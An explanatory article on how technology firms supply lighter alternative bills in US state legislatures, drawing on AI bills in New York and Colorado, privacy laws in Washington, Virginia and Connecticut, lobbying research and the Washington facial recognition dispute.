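# Industry-backed alternative bills in state AI legislation

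## What an industry-backed alternative bill is, and why legislators accept one

An industry-backed alternative bill is a bill, or a replacement text for one, that affected firms wrote, helped write or openly preferred, and that requires less of them than a rival proposal or an existing law. In the United States, technology firms have used such bills mainly in state legislatures, which have moved faster than Congress on data privacy, facial recognition and artificial intelligence (AI). State lawmakers introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's legislative tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law. The 2026 total exceeded 1,500, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), which covers the bills from startups' perspective.

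An industry-backed alternative bill gives legislators something else to vote for when firms dislike a bill. Firms can also simply try to kill the bill, which leaves no law if they succeed. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes one such effort. In November 2025, two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, were pressing New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to reject a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. The legislature had passed the bill in June over their objections.

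An alternative is harder to tell apart from an ordinary amendment. Nearly every bill changes on its way through the legislature, and companies often have good reason to point out that a definition would cover the wrong businesses. Fixing the definition leaves the bill's duties unchanged. Removing an injured person's right to sue, or replacing a duty to prevent harm with a duty to report it afterwards, produces a different bill under the same number. Many actual changes fall between these two kinds.

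Alternative bills take four forms, which differ in when the lighter text arrives:

- A first draft, offered before any rival exists. An Amazon lobbyist drafted the Virginia privacy bill that became the industry's preferred template, according to Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states. A draft like this fits the definition only once a stronger proposal turns up to compare it with.
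- A rival bill in the same session, so that a committee has two texts on one subject and can advance either of them, or neither.
- A rewrite shortly before passage or at signature. Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to cut back the New York bill, and the change took just 12 lines copied from California's weaker law, the San Francisco Public Press reported.
- A replacement after enactment. In May 2026 Colorado lawmakers introduced a bill to scrap the state's AI law in favor of rules "designed to appease the tech industry," in the words of Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026).

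### How a state bill moves, and how little time it has

Only a legislator, called the sponsor, can introduce a state bill. The bill goes to a committee, and in many states the chair can let it die by never scheduling a vote. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and the process repeats in the other chamber (Nebraska has only one). Both chambers must pass identical text before the governor can sign or veto it. So a handful of people can stop a bill at several points, often without a recorded vote. If the sponsor can tell them that the affected companies no longer object, they have one less reason to stop it.

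Short legislative sessions make this more valuable. Washington's legislature sits for 105 days in odd-numbered years and 60 in even-numbered years, under the rules in the Washington State Legislature's *History of session dates* (2026). The table gives 2026 session dates from the *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and staff numbers from NCSL's 2021 census.

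| State | Regular session in 2026 | Legislative staff in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | January 12 to March 12 | 500–999 |
| Virginia | January 14 to March 14 | 500–999 |
| Connecticut | February 4 to May 6 | 300–499 |
| Colorado | January 14 to May 13 | 300–499 |
| Texas | none | 1,000–2,000 |
| California | January 5 to August 31 | 2,000–3,000 |
| New York | from January 7, through the year | 2,000–3,000 |

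A bill still in dispute in the eighth week of a 60-day session will probably fail that year. Special sessions leave even less time. Colorado's 2025 special session on its budget and AI ran from August 21 to August 26, according to NCSL's *2025 Legislative Session Calendar* (2025).

The staff figures cover every subject a legislature deals with, and they include clerks as well as policy analysts. Nationally, staff numbers peaked in 1996. According to NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), the smallest legislatures, including those of Montana, Utah and Maine, average 160 staff, and their members earn about $18,000 a year for the equivalent of a half-time job. A complete draft bill, with consistent definitions and a memo answering the obvious objections, can save such a small staff weeks of work.

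Apart from time pressure, some legislators accept the lighter text because they think it is the best they can pass. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, a Democrat who narrowed his AI proposal for 2026, told Pluribus News that its protections were "the ones that we can get now." Others compromise to avoid a worse outcome. California passed its 2018 consumer privacy law under the threat of a ballot measure, which legislators could not have freely amended afterwards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study of that episode, describes how companies took advantage of this to weaken the bill's most aggressive provisions and add definitions that favored them.

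### The terms that make one bill lighter than another

Much of the dispute is over who can enforce the law. A private right of action lets an injured person sue, while attorney-general-only enforcement leaves every case to the state's chief law officer, whose office has a limited budget and many other statutes to enforce. Companies argue that private suits reward lawyers for pursuing minor technical violations, and that a single enforcer gives them one consistent reading of the rules. Consumer advocates answer that if only a busy official can enforce a right, it will often go unenforced. Both arguments have some merit, and which is stronger depends a good deal on how many cases the attorney general brings.

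Preemption is when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules on a subject. States do it to cities, and since 2025 federal officials have tried to do it to states. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), the Senate rejected a proposal that year to suspend state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome." Earlier that month, House leaders had signaled that a ban on state AI rules would not go into a must-pass defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The threat of preemption matters in statehouses even when attempts at it fail, because a sponsor may reasonably prefer a modest law that survives to a strict one that draws a federal lawsuit.

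AI bills also have to divide responsibility between the developer, who builds a system, and the deployer, who uses it on people. A software company that sells a résumé-screening tool is a developer, and an employer who uses it to reject applicants is a deployer. Each can argue that the other should be responsible, because the employer may not know how the tool ranks people and the software company may not know how the employer uses the rankings. In August 2025, Colorado legislators considered an "AI Sunshine Act" that would have required businesses that used an AI tool to reject someone to tell that person up to 20 factors the tool had weighed. Technology companies objected, partly because the bill would have made developers jointly liable for discrimination claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*. They objected even though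 the bill was narrower than the law it would have replaced, so breadth alone is a poor basis for classifying these bills.

### Lobbying as help for people who already agree

Political scientists long described lobbying either as a trade of campaign money for votes or as persuasion. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that neither account fits what lobbyists do. Both imply that lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators, but they spend most of their effort on firm allies. The sums also seem too small to buy votes. One careful estimate found that farm groups had raised their contributions by only $180 per vote around the 1985 farm bill.

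In Hall and Deardorff's explanation, a legislator divides a fixed stock of staff time, information and attention between one issue, A, and everything else. If progress on A is graphed against progress on other issues, a budget line shows the combinations she can achieve with that stock, and she picks the one she likes best. Lobbyists move the line outward, without changing her preferences, by supplying research, draft text, speeches and counts of likely votes.

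A lobbyist's help does more for her issue when it matches the office's own effort than when it is given unconditionally. Suppose an office has 100 hours and would give 20 of them to privacy. A lobbyist who hands over 20 hours of finished work with no conditions leaves the office with, in effect, 120 hours. If it keeps the same proportions, it puts 24 toward privacy, a gain of only 4. If she instead matches each hour the office spends on privacy with one of her own, the office's usual 20 hours yield 40 hours of progress for the same 20 hours of her work. Hall and Deardorff thought matching was closer to real lobbying. A draft bill is a good example, since it is useless until a member introduces it and starts spending her own time and political capital on it.

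The theory implies that lobbyists should help their strongest allies most, favor committee chairs and others who get more done per hour, and mostly ignore opponents. Persuasion makes sense when a legislator has weak views and faces a public vote whose result is in doubt. The theory also implies that studies relating lobbying contacts to votes will understate lobbying's influence, because much of the help goes into drafting and coalition-building, and the vote may never have been in question.

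Hall and Deardorff built the model on Congress and offered its predictions as hypotheses for others to test. A more serious limitation for alternative bills is that the model assumes the legislator and lobbyist want the same thing. A senator who wants a privacy law and a company that wants one that is cheap to comply with agree that some bill should pass, but perhaps on little else. Hall and Deardorff left such cases for later work, noting that lobbyists who share a legislator's goal but differ on specifics may have reason to mislead. Many disputes over alternative bills seem to involve this kind of disagreement.

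Nobody in this account has to be corrupt. The legislator is grateful for help with something she already wanted to do. But groups with money can afford to help more often, so, as Hall and Deardorff put it, "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised."

### What research on model bills has found

The best-studied supplier of ready-made bill text is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills, templates meant to be introduced in several states. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) matched an internal ALEC list of 231 state enactments from 1995 with a survey of legislators from the same year. Its statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC enactments in states where legislators spent the least time on policy work, and about two in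 states where they spent the most.

He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those who held no committee leadership posts were likely to take about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC models, compared with 7 percent for those who held three or more. The gap was wider among the most conservative members, at 35 percent compared with 10 percent. He could not distinguish any effect among the most liberal members.

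That null result limits how far the numbers apply to AI, where prominent sponsors such as Maroney in Connecticut and Alex Bores in New York are Democrats. The mechanism may still apply. Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, said even progressive colleagues introduced ALEC bills because, without staff, "we don't know what we don't know." Hertel-Fernandez acknowledged other limits. He had one year of data, and ALEC had compiled the list itself, although he matched nearly all the entries for the ten states to real legislation. He also could not show that the same legislators would have passed different laws with more staff.

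Thin staffing cannot be the whole explanation, because California has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country yet relies heavily on outside drafts. Bill analyses there name any outside group that wrote a bill and found a legislator to introduce it. According to *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), such groups were behind 40 percent of the bills introduced from 1993 to 2014 and over 60 percent of those that became law. Legislators used fewer of these bills as they gained experience, which fits Hertel-Fernandez's finding about junior members.

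"Copy, Paste, Legislate," a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, is the usual reference for how often legislators copy model bills. Reporters ran a text-matching program on nearly a million bills from eight years and found at least 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of those copies became law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry.

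A Colorado senator relied on this subsidy when he introduced an ALEC-model bill on asbestos lawsuits. He said he had not written it, and he left the explaining to "my experts." One of them was a lawyer who co-chaired an ALEC task force and had testified for the same model bill in at least 13 states. The senator said he had not known that the lawyer also worked for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Colorado's legislators rejected the bill twice, even though the senator had been given both the text and a witness.

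The 10,000 figure understates copying because the program missed bills that reworded a borrowed idea. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used nearly 1,000 leaked proposals and tried to detect shared concepts as well as shared wording. They estimated that 1,573 laws passed between 1995 and 2013 came from those proposals. That is about 83 a year, but ALEC counted 231 for 1995 alone. Perhaps 1995 was an unusual year, or perhaps the count depends a lot on who does it and how. A match shows where a bill's wording came from, but not whether the bill was any good or kept a stronger one from passing.

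Businesses are not the only groups that write template bills. In California's 2011–12 session, the most frequent outside sponsors were unions and liberal public-interest groups, including civil-liberties organizations, according to Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation*. On AI, the consumer group Public Citizen offers templates on deepfakes, chatbots and health-insurance decisions in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*, and its staff will adapt them to a state and support the legislators trying to pass them. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, this help is the same subsidy that industry groups provide. A consumer group's template can also be the stronger bill that an industry alternative competes with.

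### Judging a lighter bill

Who wrote a bill is therefore weak evidence of whether the law is worth having. It is more useful to compare the lighter bill with its stronger rival, to see which duties and remedies were dropped, and with no law at all, to see whether anyone gained a protection. It is also useful to check whether legislators later strengthened the law and whether the attorney general brought any cases under it. Only this later record can show whether a light bill is a first step, as supporters often say, or ends the legislature's work on the issue, as critics say.

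A privacy law that doesn't allow private lawsuits may be much weaker than the bill it beat and still much better than what consumers had before. Hertel-Fernandez could treat each ALEC success as a loss for labor and the left because a bill that weakens unions is plainly a loss for them, but that reasoning does not apply to a modest privacy or AI law.

The most serious charge against these bills is displacement, in which a lighter bill passes instead of a stronger one that could have passed. That charge is hard to prove because nobody can observe a vote that did not happen. Leaders rarely schedule votes they expect to lose, and members have little reason to declare a position before they must. The people most likely to know whether the stronger bill could have passed also have a stake in the answer. Advocates of the strict bill will tend to say it had the votes, lobbyists will say it did not,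 and a sponsor who settled has good reason to agree with the lobbyists.

The quality of the evidence about what would have happened without the lighter text depends mostly on when that text appeared. If a company supplied the first draft, there may never have been a stronger bill to vote on. If both bills were introduced in the same session, the stronger one may at least have received a committee vote or passed one chamber. If the lighter text replaced a law already enacted, the doubt is whether the stricter law would have worked as written. In New York, both chambers had passed the stronger AI bill before it was rewritten, so the remaining unknown is what Governor Hochul would have done if that bill had been the only one she could sign.

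## Writing the first draft: privacy bills in Washington and Virginia

Consumer privacy is the best-documented case of companies supplying the first draft of a state law. It began in Washington, the home state of Microsoft and Amazon, where legislators tried and failed every year from 2019 to 2022 to pass a bill that Microsoft had helped shape. Virginia passed a slimmer version on its first try in 2021, and lobbyists then took that version to other states.

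### Washington's four attempts

Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Democrat, introduced the Washington Privacy Act (SB 5376) in January 2019. It drew on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covered companies with personal data on more than 100,000 Washington residents, and data brokers with data on more than 25,000, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *The Washington Privacy Act* (2019). According to GeekWire, companies' main duties were to disclose why and how they used personal data, assess the risks of using it, and delete it on request under certain conditions, for instance if they no longer had a business reason to keep it. The bill also set rules for facial recognition, including a warrant requirement for public agencies that wanted to track individuals.

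Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, phoned legislators to win support for the bill, and its chief privacy officer, Julie Brill, testified in favor. Ryan Harkins, a senior policy director, marked up the final draft and crossed out sections he considered unsatisfactory, Issue One reported. Smith expected Washington's framework to become the de facto standard worldwide because it would bind both Microsoft and Amazon. If he was right, an exemption in the bill would matter far beyond Washington.

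The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington backed a rival bill with stricter data rules and a ban on facial recognition until it was vetted for bias. Microsoft lobbied against the rival bill, according to Shankar Narayan, who directed the chapter's technology project. After Carlyle's bill passed the Senate, he and Narayan argued about it at a public event in Seattle. Carlyle said the ACLU was free to reject a good bill while holding out for a perfect one, whereas he lived "in the world of making meaningful steps forward." He regarded the companies' involvement as ordinary consultation and objected to the suggestion that they had designed the bill. Narayan answered that a company could keep using his data "because there's so many exemptions and loopholes." He also thought companies were backing weak state laws so that they could later ask Congress to replace the patchwork with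 an even weaker federal law.

The point about exemptions is easier to judge than the one about motives. If a company may refuse to delete data whenever it has a business reason to keep it, the company largely decides how far the right to deletion extends. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Necessary Changes to the Washington Privacy Act (Substitute SB 5376)* (2019) similarly warned against laws that "only enshrine the status quo." But Washington residents had no general right to deletion, and even a qualified one would have forced companies to answer requests.

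The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on March 6. Democrats controlled the whole state government, so many people assumed the bill would become law, according to Austin Smith's *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act* (2019). House members then added stronger consumer protections, including stricter duties on facial recognition. On April 9 the House Appropriations Committee cut the text down to statements of intent, according to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019), so the bill was still pending but contained no rules. Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and the Association of Washington Business then joined closed-door negotiations over a new text, according to Biometric Update's *Advocacy groups slam closed-door negotiations with big tech*. The House missed its April 17 deadline without a deal.

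Carlyle tried again in 2020 with SB 6281. Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank whose funders include many technology companies, called it "the most comprehensive state privacy legislation proposed to date" and praised its limits on data collection and automated profiling (Future of Privacy Forum, 2020). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, conceded that the bill covered some things California's law did not, such as how companies use data, but considered it much weaker overall.

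This time both chambers passed the bill, but in different forms. The House version let people sue, while the Senate version left enforcement to the attorney general alone, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Another One Bites the Dust* (2020). The chambers had not reconciled the two versions when the session ended on March 12. The legislature did pass a separate bill, SB 6280, on government use of facial recognition.

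*Washington & Florida Privacy Bills Die on the Vine This Week* (2021), from the retail trade group RILA, reports that the 2021 version, SB 5062, passed the Senate 48–1 with strong business support. In March Samantha Kersul, a lobbyist for TechNet, whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, told legislators it was "the most well-worked and well-negotiated privacy bill in the country," but in April she urged them to reject it. Sanders's *Industry-backed digital privacy bill sees head-spinning changes* traces the reversal to Representative Drew Hansen, a Democratic committee chair who had added a limited private right of action. People could seek a court order to stop a company from violating their privacy, but they could not collect damages. Kersul nonetheless warned of "opening the floodgates for class-action liabilities."

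Her warning had some basis, since companies must pay to defend even a suit without damages, and a later legislature could add damages. Still, the companies had promoted the bill for three years and turned against it because of a weak right to sue. That suggests they cared more about who could enforce the law than about most of the duties in it.

Many privacy advocates also wanted the bill to fail. Bill Block of the ACLU testified that the bill's budget would fully fund only one lawyer in the attorney general's office and assumed three investigations a year, none leading to a prosecution. According to The Nexus, an activist's blog, Representative Shelley Kloba had a stricter rival bill, the People's Privacy Act (HB 1433). In *Rep. Shelley Kloba statement*, Kloba argued that letting people sue but not collect damages would give companies too little reason to comply. She also objected that companies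 would have unlimited chances to fix violations before facing penalties.

Other advocates disagreed. Consumer Reports' *Washington Privacy Act Fails to Advance* supported the House changes, including a requirement that companies honor a browser signal opting people out of data sales everywhere at once. All 19 Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee voted for Hansen's version and all 13 Republicans against it, but the session ended on April 25 without a law. The act failed again in 2022. That May, Feathers and Ng (2022), reporters at the investigative technology news site The Markup, noted in *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* that legislators had reintroduced the act every year and never passed it.

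Washington offers better evidence than most states about whether a stronger law could have passed. A bill with a right to sue had a majority in the House in 2020 but could not get through the Senate. Neither that bill nor Carlyle's became law, so his did not displace a stronger one. Each side preferred no law to one with the other's enforcement clause, and Washington residents got only a 2023 law on health data. This makes Carlyle's remark about the perfect and the good seem fairer, though it applies equally to the companies that abandoned his bill over injunctions.

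### Amazon's draft in Virginia

Virginia's legislators had no comparable fight because nobody had prepared a competing bill. Senator Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. The lobbyist worked for Spotts Fain Consulting, which Amazon paid $144,000 between May 2019 and April 2021, according to Issue One. The lobbyist had Washington's bill to work from, and EFF pointed out the resemblance while the Virginia bill was still before the legislature. CPO Magazine reported that Marsden had also consulted Microsoft and large financial companies.

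Amazon had been building political influence in Virginia for years. Its political donations there rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Reuters obtained confidential Amazon documents in which the company counted the Virginia law as a lobbying victory, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Internal Documents Reveal How Amazon Built Corporate Lobbying Machine* (2021). *The Tech Industry Playbook to Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, by the racial-justice group Color of Change, reports that Amazon had picked out Marsden years earlier under a program for cultivating friendly lawmakers, which the company called "watering-the-flowers." This fits quite well with Hall and Deardorff's account, in which lobbyists put their effort into legislators who are already inclined to help, but it doesn't prove that donations bought the law.

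Legislators introduced the bill in January 2021, and both chambers had passed it by March 2, less than seven weeks later. Morning Consult's *Virginia's Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint* attributed the speed mainly to the lack of debate over a private right of action, the issue that repeatedly stalled Washington's legislature. Few lawmakers publicly objected to leaving that right out, even though Democrats controlled the state.

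Marsden defended the process. He acknowledged that the people most affected had written the text and that some would call this self-serving, but said "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." He also called privacy groups "asleep at the switch." By February, EFF was asking Virginians to write to a House committee and consumer groups were sending legislators a joint letter, but the bill they were trying to amend was close to passing. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington told Feathers and Ng that advocates felt outnumbered by a coordinated national campaign. Marsden has a point that privacy groups had no draft of their own, but a small group that works in dozens of states can't easily have one ready for each 46-day session.

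When legislators had technical questions, they turned to FPF. At a Senate committee hearing, Marsden introduced FPF's senior counsel, Stacey Gray, as an expert "not advocating for any position or any industry." He said the group had "some corporate funding" but did not mention that Amazon had referred him to it or had told him Amazon was a funder.

The influence of the money is disputed. FPF told Feathers and Ng that large technology companies supplied only a "small percentage" of its funding and that donors did not set its agenda. The reporters found that more than 75 percent of its listed funders were technology companies. Both statements could be true, because the reporters counted funders rather than dollars. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski told The Register (2022) that it "isn't accurate" to imply that Gray's views directly represent Big Tech's.

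FPF also disclosed its backing in comments on Washington's 2019 bill, where it stated that privacy officers from more than 150 companies supported the organization (Future of Privacy Forum, 2019). It took a "neutral" position on that bill, but after Polonetsky praised the 2020 bill, "neutral" no longer accurately described FPF's stance on this kind of law.

Gray may well have answered every question honestly, but the larger problem was that legislators heard so little from anyone else. After the law passed, she joined a 10-member committee to recommend how to implement it. The other members included a former general counsel of an industry coalition and a representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), but no one from a consumer or privacy group.

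### What the Virginia law contains and omits

The law took effect on January 1, 2023. Its main provisions are:

- It covers businesses with data on at least 100,000 Virginians, or on 25,000 if they make half their revenue from selling personal data.
- People can see, correct and delete their data. They can also opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about them.
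- Companies need consent before they use sensitive data, a category that critics consider too narrow.
- Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company time to fix the violation.

The Virginia bill omits a private right of action and does not require companies to honor a single opt-out signal from a browser. People have to opt out company by company, which the consumer group PIRG described in *Industry-Approved Privacy Bill Nears Passage in Virginia* as hunting through the procedures of hundreds of firms. Consumer Reports also wanted people to be able to appoint someone to opt out for them.

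The least visible omission is a firm limit on data collection. Virginia requires companies to collect only the data they need for the purposes they disclose, so a recipe app could log which other apps people use if its privacy policy listed advertising research as a purpose. Maryland's 2024 law instead limits collection to the data a company needs to provide what the customer requested, and a recipe app doesn't need that log to show someone a recipe.

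Supporters liked the law's brevity. It had ten sections on eight pages, while the GDPR has nearly 100 articles. Tom Foulkes of the Software Alliance, a trade group, told Morning Consult that Washington's template and Virginia's bill were both easier for businesses to implement. The law gave Virginians several rights that most Americans lacked in 2021. The Amazon draft probably did not displace a stronger bill in Virginia that year, since none was close to passing, but its effect on other states is harder to excuse.

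### How the template spread

In April 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* examined legislation, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and identified 14 states with bills that used Virginia's framework or something weaker. According to The Markup's *New Privacy Laws Are Coming, but They May Not Be Privacy-Friendly* (2021), a bill fell into this group if it required people to opt out to avoid tracking and gave them no right to sue, or if it did not address these questions.

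The 14 bills have similar contents, but companies did not necessarily write them. Sponsors in Illinois and Kentucky told The Markup that they had not consulted industry. They and their staff had looked at what other states were doing and arrived at much the same framework. A template written by a lobbyist can spread this way long after the lobbyist has stopped working on it. In Florida, by contrast, a bill that started from California's law lost its private right of action in a Senate committee after intense lobbying, and ended up close to Virginia's.

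Feathers and Ng extended the search to 31 states in 2022. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented five large technology companies or two of their industry groups while privacy bills were pending. Seventy-five had ties to a single California firm. Many of the 445 were probably also working on other matters. The total is probably low because records from several states were missing.

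According to the reporters, a lawyer for California technology companies phoned Utah Senator Kirk Cullimore in late 2019, suggested that the state pass a business-friendly privacy law before it faced pressure for a stricter one, and sent him proposed text. Cullimore introduced it. He later presented substitute text with help from a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition (SPSC), and the governor signed the bill in March 2022. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that asked for stronger protections at the public hearings.

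SPSC appears in most of these fights. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Comcast, along with companies from other industries. R.J. Cross of PIRG said in The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* that SPSC formed in 2008, shortly after Illinois passed a biometric privacy law that let people sue. She said the group had gotten the right to sue removed in "just about" every state where it lobbied. Cross is an opponent of the group, and some of those bills might have lost the clause without its lobbying.

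In Connecticut, opposition to a stronger privacy bill led lawmakers to the lighter text. Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff introduced the stronger bill, which included a private right of action, in 2020. He recalled a hearing room "literally filled with every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford." The bill failed, and so did a new version in 2021, after hospitals, health insurers, carmakers and retailers joined technology groups in opposing it. Duff gave up on the stronger provisions and supported a separate bill. Senator James Maroney said the legislature's drafting office "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology."

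Maroney's bill became law in 2022, after he negotiated the final language with Andrew Kingman, SPSC's lawyer. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said that his organization supported it only to keep an even weaker version from passing, according to Issue One. Kingman has since promoted the law in other states as "consumer-friendly," and the support from Consumer Reports helped make it look like a consensus. The industry had already defeated Duff's stronger bill, which failed twice in committee, before it supplied the lighter text as a replacement.

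By 2024 lobbyists had several templates to choose from. Advocates and legislators told The Record that the choice depended on a state's politics:

| Template | How it differs from Virginia's law | Where lobbyists promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (2022) | No right to correct data or opt out of profiling; no consent rule for sensitive data | Republican states |
| Virginia (2021) | – | Republican states |
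| Connecticut (2022) | Companies must honor a universal opt-out signal | Democratic states |
| Delaware (2023) | Close to Connecticut's, with a broader right to delete data and protection for pregnancy status | Democratic states |

In 2023, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Montana Republican, wanted to model his privacy bill on Connecticut's law. Industry lobbyists agreed, then tried to weaken his bill. According to Issue One, Kingman praised the draft at a hearing while privately urging Zolnikov to abandon the Connecticut model. Then someone sent Zolnikov testimony from Maryland in which a technology lobbyist had asked for Connecticut's text without changes. Zolnikov asked The Record "how come in Maryland the Connecticut bill is good enough" but not in Montana.

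He kept most of what he wanted, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. It was the first Republican-controlled legislature to pass a law close to Connecticut's, according to Byte Back's *Montana Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2023). The bill also halved the usual threshold to 50,000 residents, in keeping with Montana's small population.

Montana fits poorly with the theory that thinly staffed legislatures accept whatever text they receive, because few legislatures have less staff. Zolnikov's own explanation to Murphy (2025) was that in a small state "all the big power brokers don't have people on the ground." He had also sponsored a stronger privacy bill in 2019, so he knew the subject better than most part-time legislators, which may have made up for much of the lack of staff.

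Zolnikov used an industry-approved template as a minimum, and legislators elsewhere did the same. Senator Raj Mukherji of New Jersey resisted pressure to adopt Connecticut's text and passed a stricter bill in January 2024. Delegate Sara Love of Maryland began with Delaware's law and strengthened it, though lobbyists wanted no changes. If the Virginia template was meant to limit how strict state laws could be, it succeeded much better on private lawsuits than on other provisions.

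### What the lobbying totals can show

Issue One tried to measure this influence in its study of Washington, Virginia, Connecticut, Alaska, Utah, Montana and Maine. The study dates from late 2025 or early 2026, since it treats the 2025 sessions as over and the 2026 sessions as upcoming. Its researchers read bill texts, watched hearing recordings, and compared lobbying disclosures from before and after a privacy bill appeared. In Washington, Microsoft's spending rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to just over $1 million in 2019. Amazon's rose more than sixfold, to $2.3 million.

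These totals cover everything a company lobbied on. Microsoft and Amazon are among Washington's largest employers and have many interests in the state capital besides privacy, so the privacy bill may account for much of the increase or little of it. The percentages can also mislead. Apple's spending grew by 4,453 percent, but only from a little over $1,000 to $52,500. For the Internet Association, another trade group, the study compares 2017 with 2018, before anyone had introduced the bill. The study's baseline for Connecticut includes 2020, when lobbyists were already filling Duff's hearing room, so it may understate the change there.

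Only Maine's figures refer to particular bills, because clients there must report each month which bills they lobbied on. Legislators considered two competing privacy bills in the 2023–24 session. Representative Maggie O'Neil's would have limited data collection and let people sue. Senator Lisa Keim's followed the Virginia and Connecticut models, and lobbyists for Meta and Charter Communications had worked with her on the initial draft. SPSC spent $44,217 in months when it reported lobbying on nothing else. O'Neil's bill generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Neither bill passed.

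That is a modest sum for helping to stop a law, and the Connecticut figure is even smaller. SPSC reported spending $4,056 there in 2021 and 2022, when Kingman negotiated the final text with Maroney. Access and expertise seem to have mattered more than money. Spending totals therefore leave out much of what happened, and the testimony and drafting histories are the stronger part of Issue One's evidence. Issue One campaigns for stricter laws, and it chose its seven states as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

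### The case for uniform rules

Industry groups say they want every state to adopt the same text because following different state laws is costly. The number of laws gives this argument some weight. By November 2026, 23 states had comprehensive privacy laws, four of them passed that year, according to CCIA (2026). A company that operates nationally has to check whether each state counts a given transfer of data as a sale, which data require consent, and which businesses are exempt. It has to check again when states amend their laws, as Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire did in 2026.

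Much of this work costs about the same whether a company has a hundred employees or a hundred thousand. Carl Szabo of the industry group NetChoice told The Record that small businesses find it "incredibly hard" to afford compliance with many different, sometimes conflicting laws. The thresholds in these laws weaken his argument, since most corner shops do not hold data on 100,000 residents of one state, though a small company with a popular website might.

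Some legislators who did not like lobbyists found the argument persuasive. Marjorie Smith, a Democratic representative in New Hampshire, thought it made sense for as many states as possible to pass roughly the same law while Congress did nothing. Love initially agreed, but changed her mind when she considered that the same companies already adjust their practices to European rules. She concluded that consistency was an excuse for keeping the language weak.

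The argument for uniformity supports a strong law as much as a weak one. If every state had adopted Hansen's version of the Washington bill, which included a right to sue, companies would have had a single text to follow. Leaving enforcement to attorneys general also doesn't give a national company one consistent reading of the rules, because each state's attorney general would enforce that state's law separately.

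Color of Change goes further and blames the industry for creating the patchwork it complains about. The Montana episode supports this, since lobbyists who wanted consistency above all would have welcomed a second state with Connecticut's law. But legislators such as Mukherji and Love also deliberately added to the differences because they wanted more protection than the templates offered. Companies could avoid some of the complexity by applying the strictest state's rules everywhere, but they would lose revenue from data they could lawfully use in other states. That loss may be the larger part of their objection.

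Narayan predicted in 2019 that companies would use weak state laws to argue for a weaker federal one. In November 2026 CCIA was citing the patchwork of state laws as a reason for a national framework, although the growing number of laws supports that argument whether they are weak or strong. Congress has not passed such a framework. Privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because of disagreement over whether they should override state laws.

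## Regulating instead of pausing: facial recognition in Washington

Washington passed SB 6280, its facial recognition law, in 2020, the same year its privacy act failed. The law came out of a dispute over whether to pause government use of the technology or regulate it. The ACLU of Washington and groups representing immigrants, Muslims and criminal defense lawyers wanted a moratorium, a ban that lasts for a set period or until conditions are met. Microsoft wanted rules that would let agencies keep using the technology.

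Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a numerical template and compares it with other templates. One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching compares an unknown face with a database of known people. Police use it to look for suspects, and a false match can lead them to the wrong person.

### The two moratorium bills

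Representative Cindy Ryu, a Democrat, introduced HB 1654 in January 2019. The ACLU had drafted it, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. Under Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1654* (2019), no state or local agency could obtain or use a facial recognition system until three things had happened:

- The attorney general had certified that independent testers found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age in the five most common systems.
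- A task force of 15 people from communities with a history of being under surveillance had reported on the likely effects on civil rights.
- The legislature had passed a law confirming these steps and restricting how agencies could use the technology.

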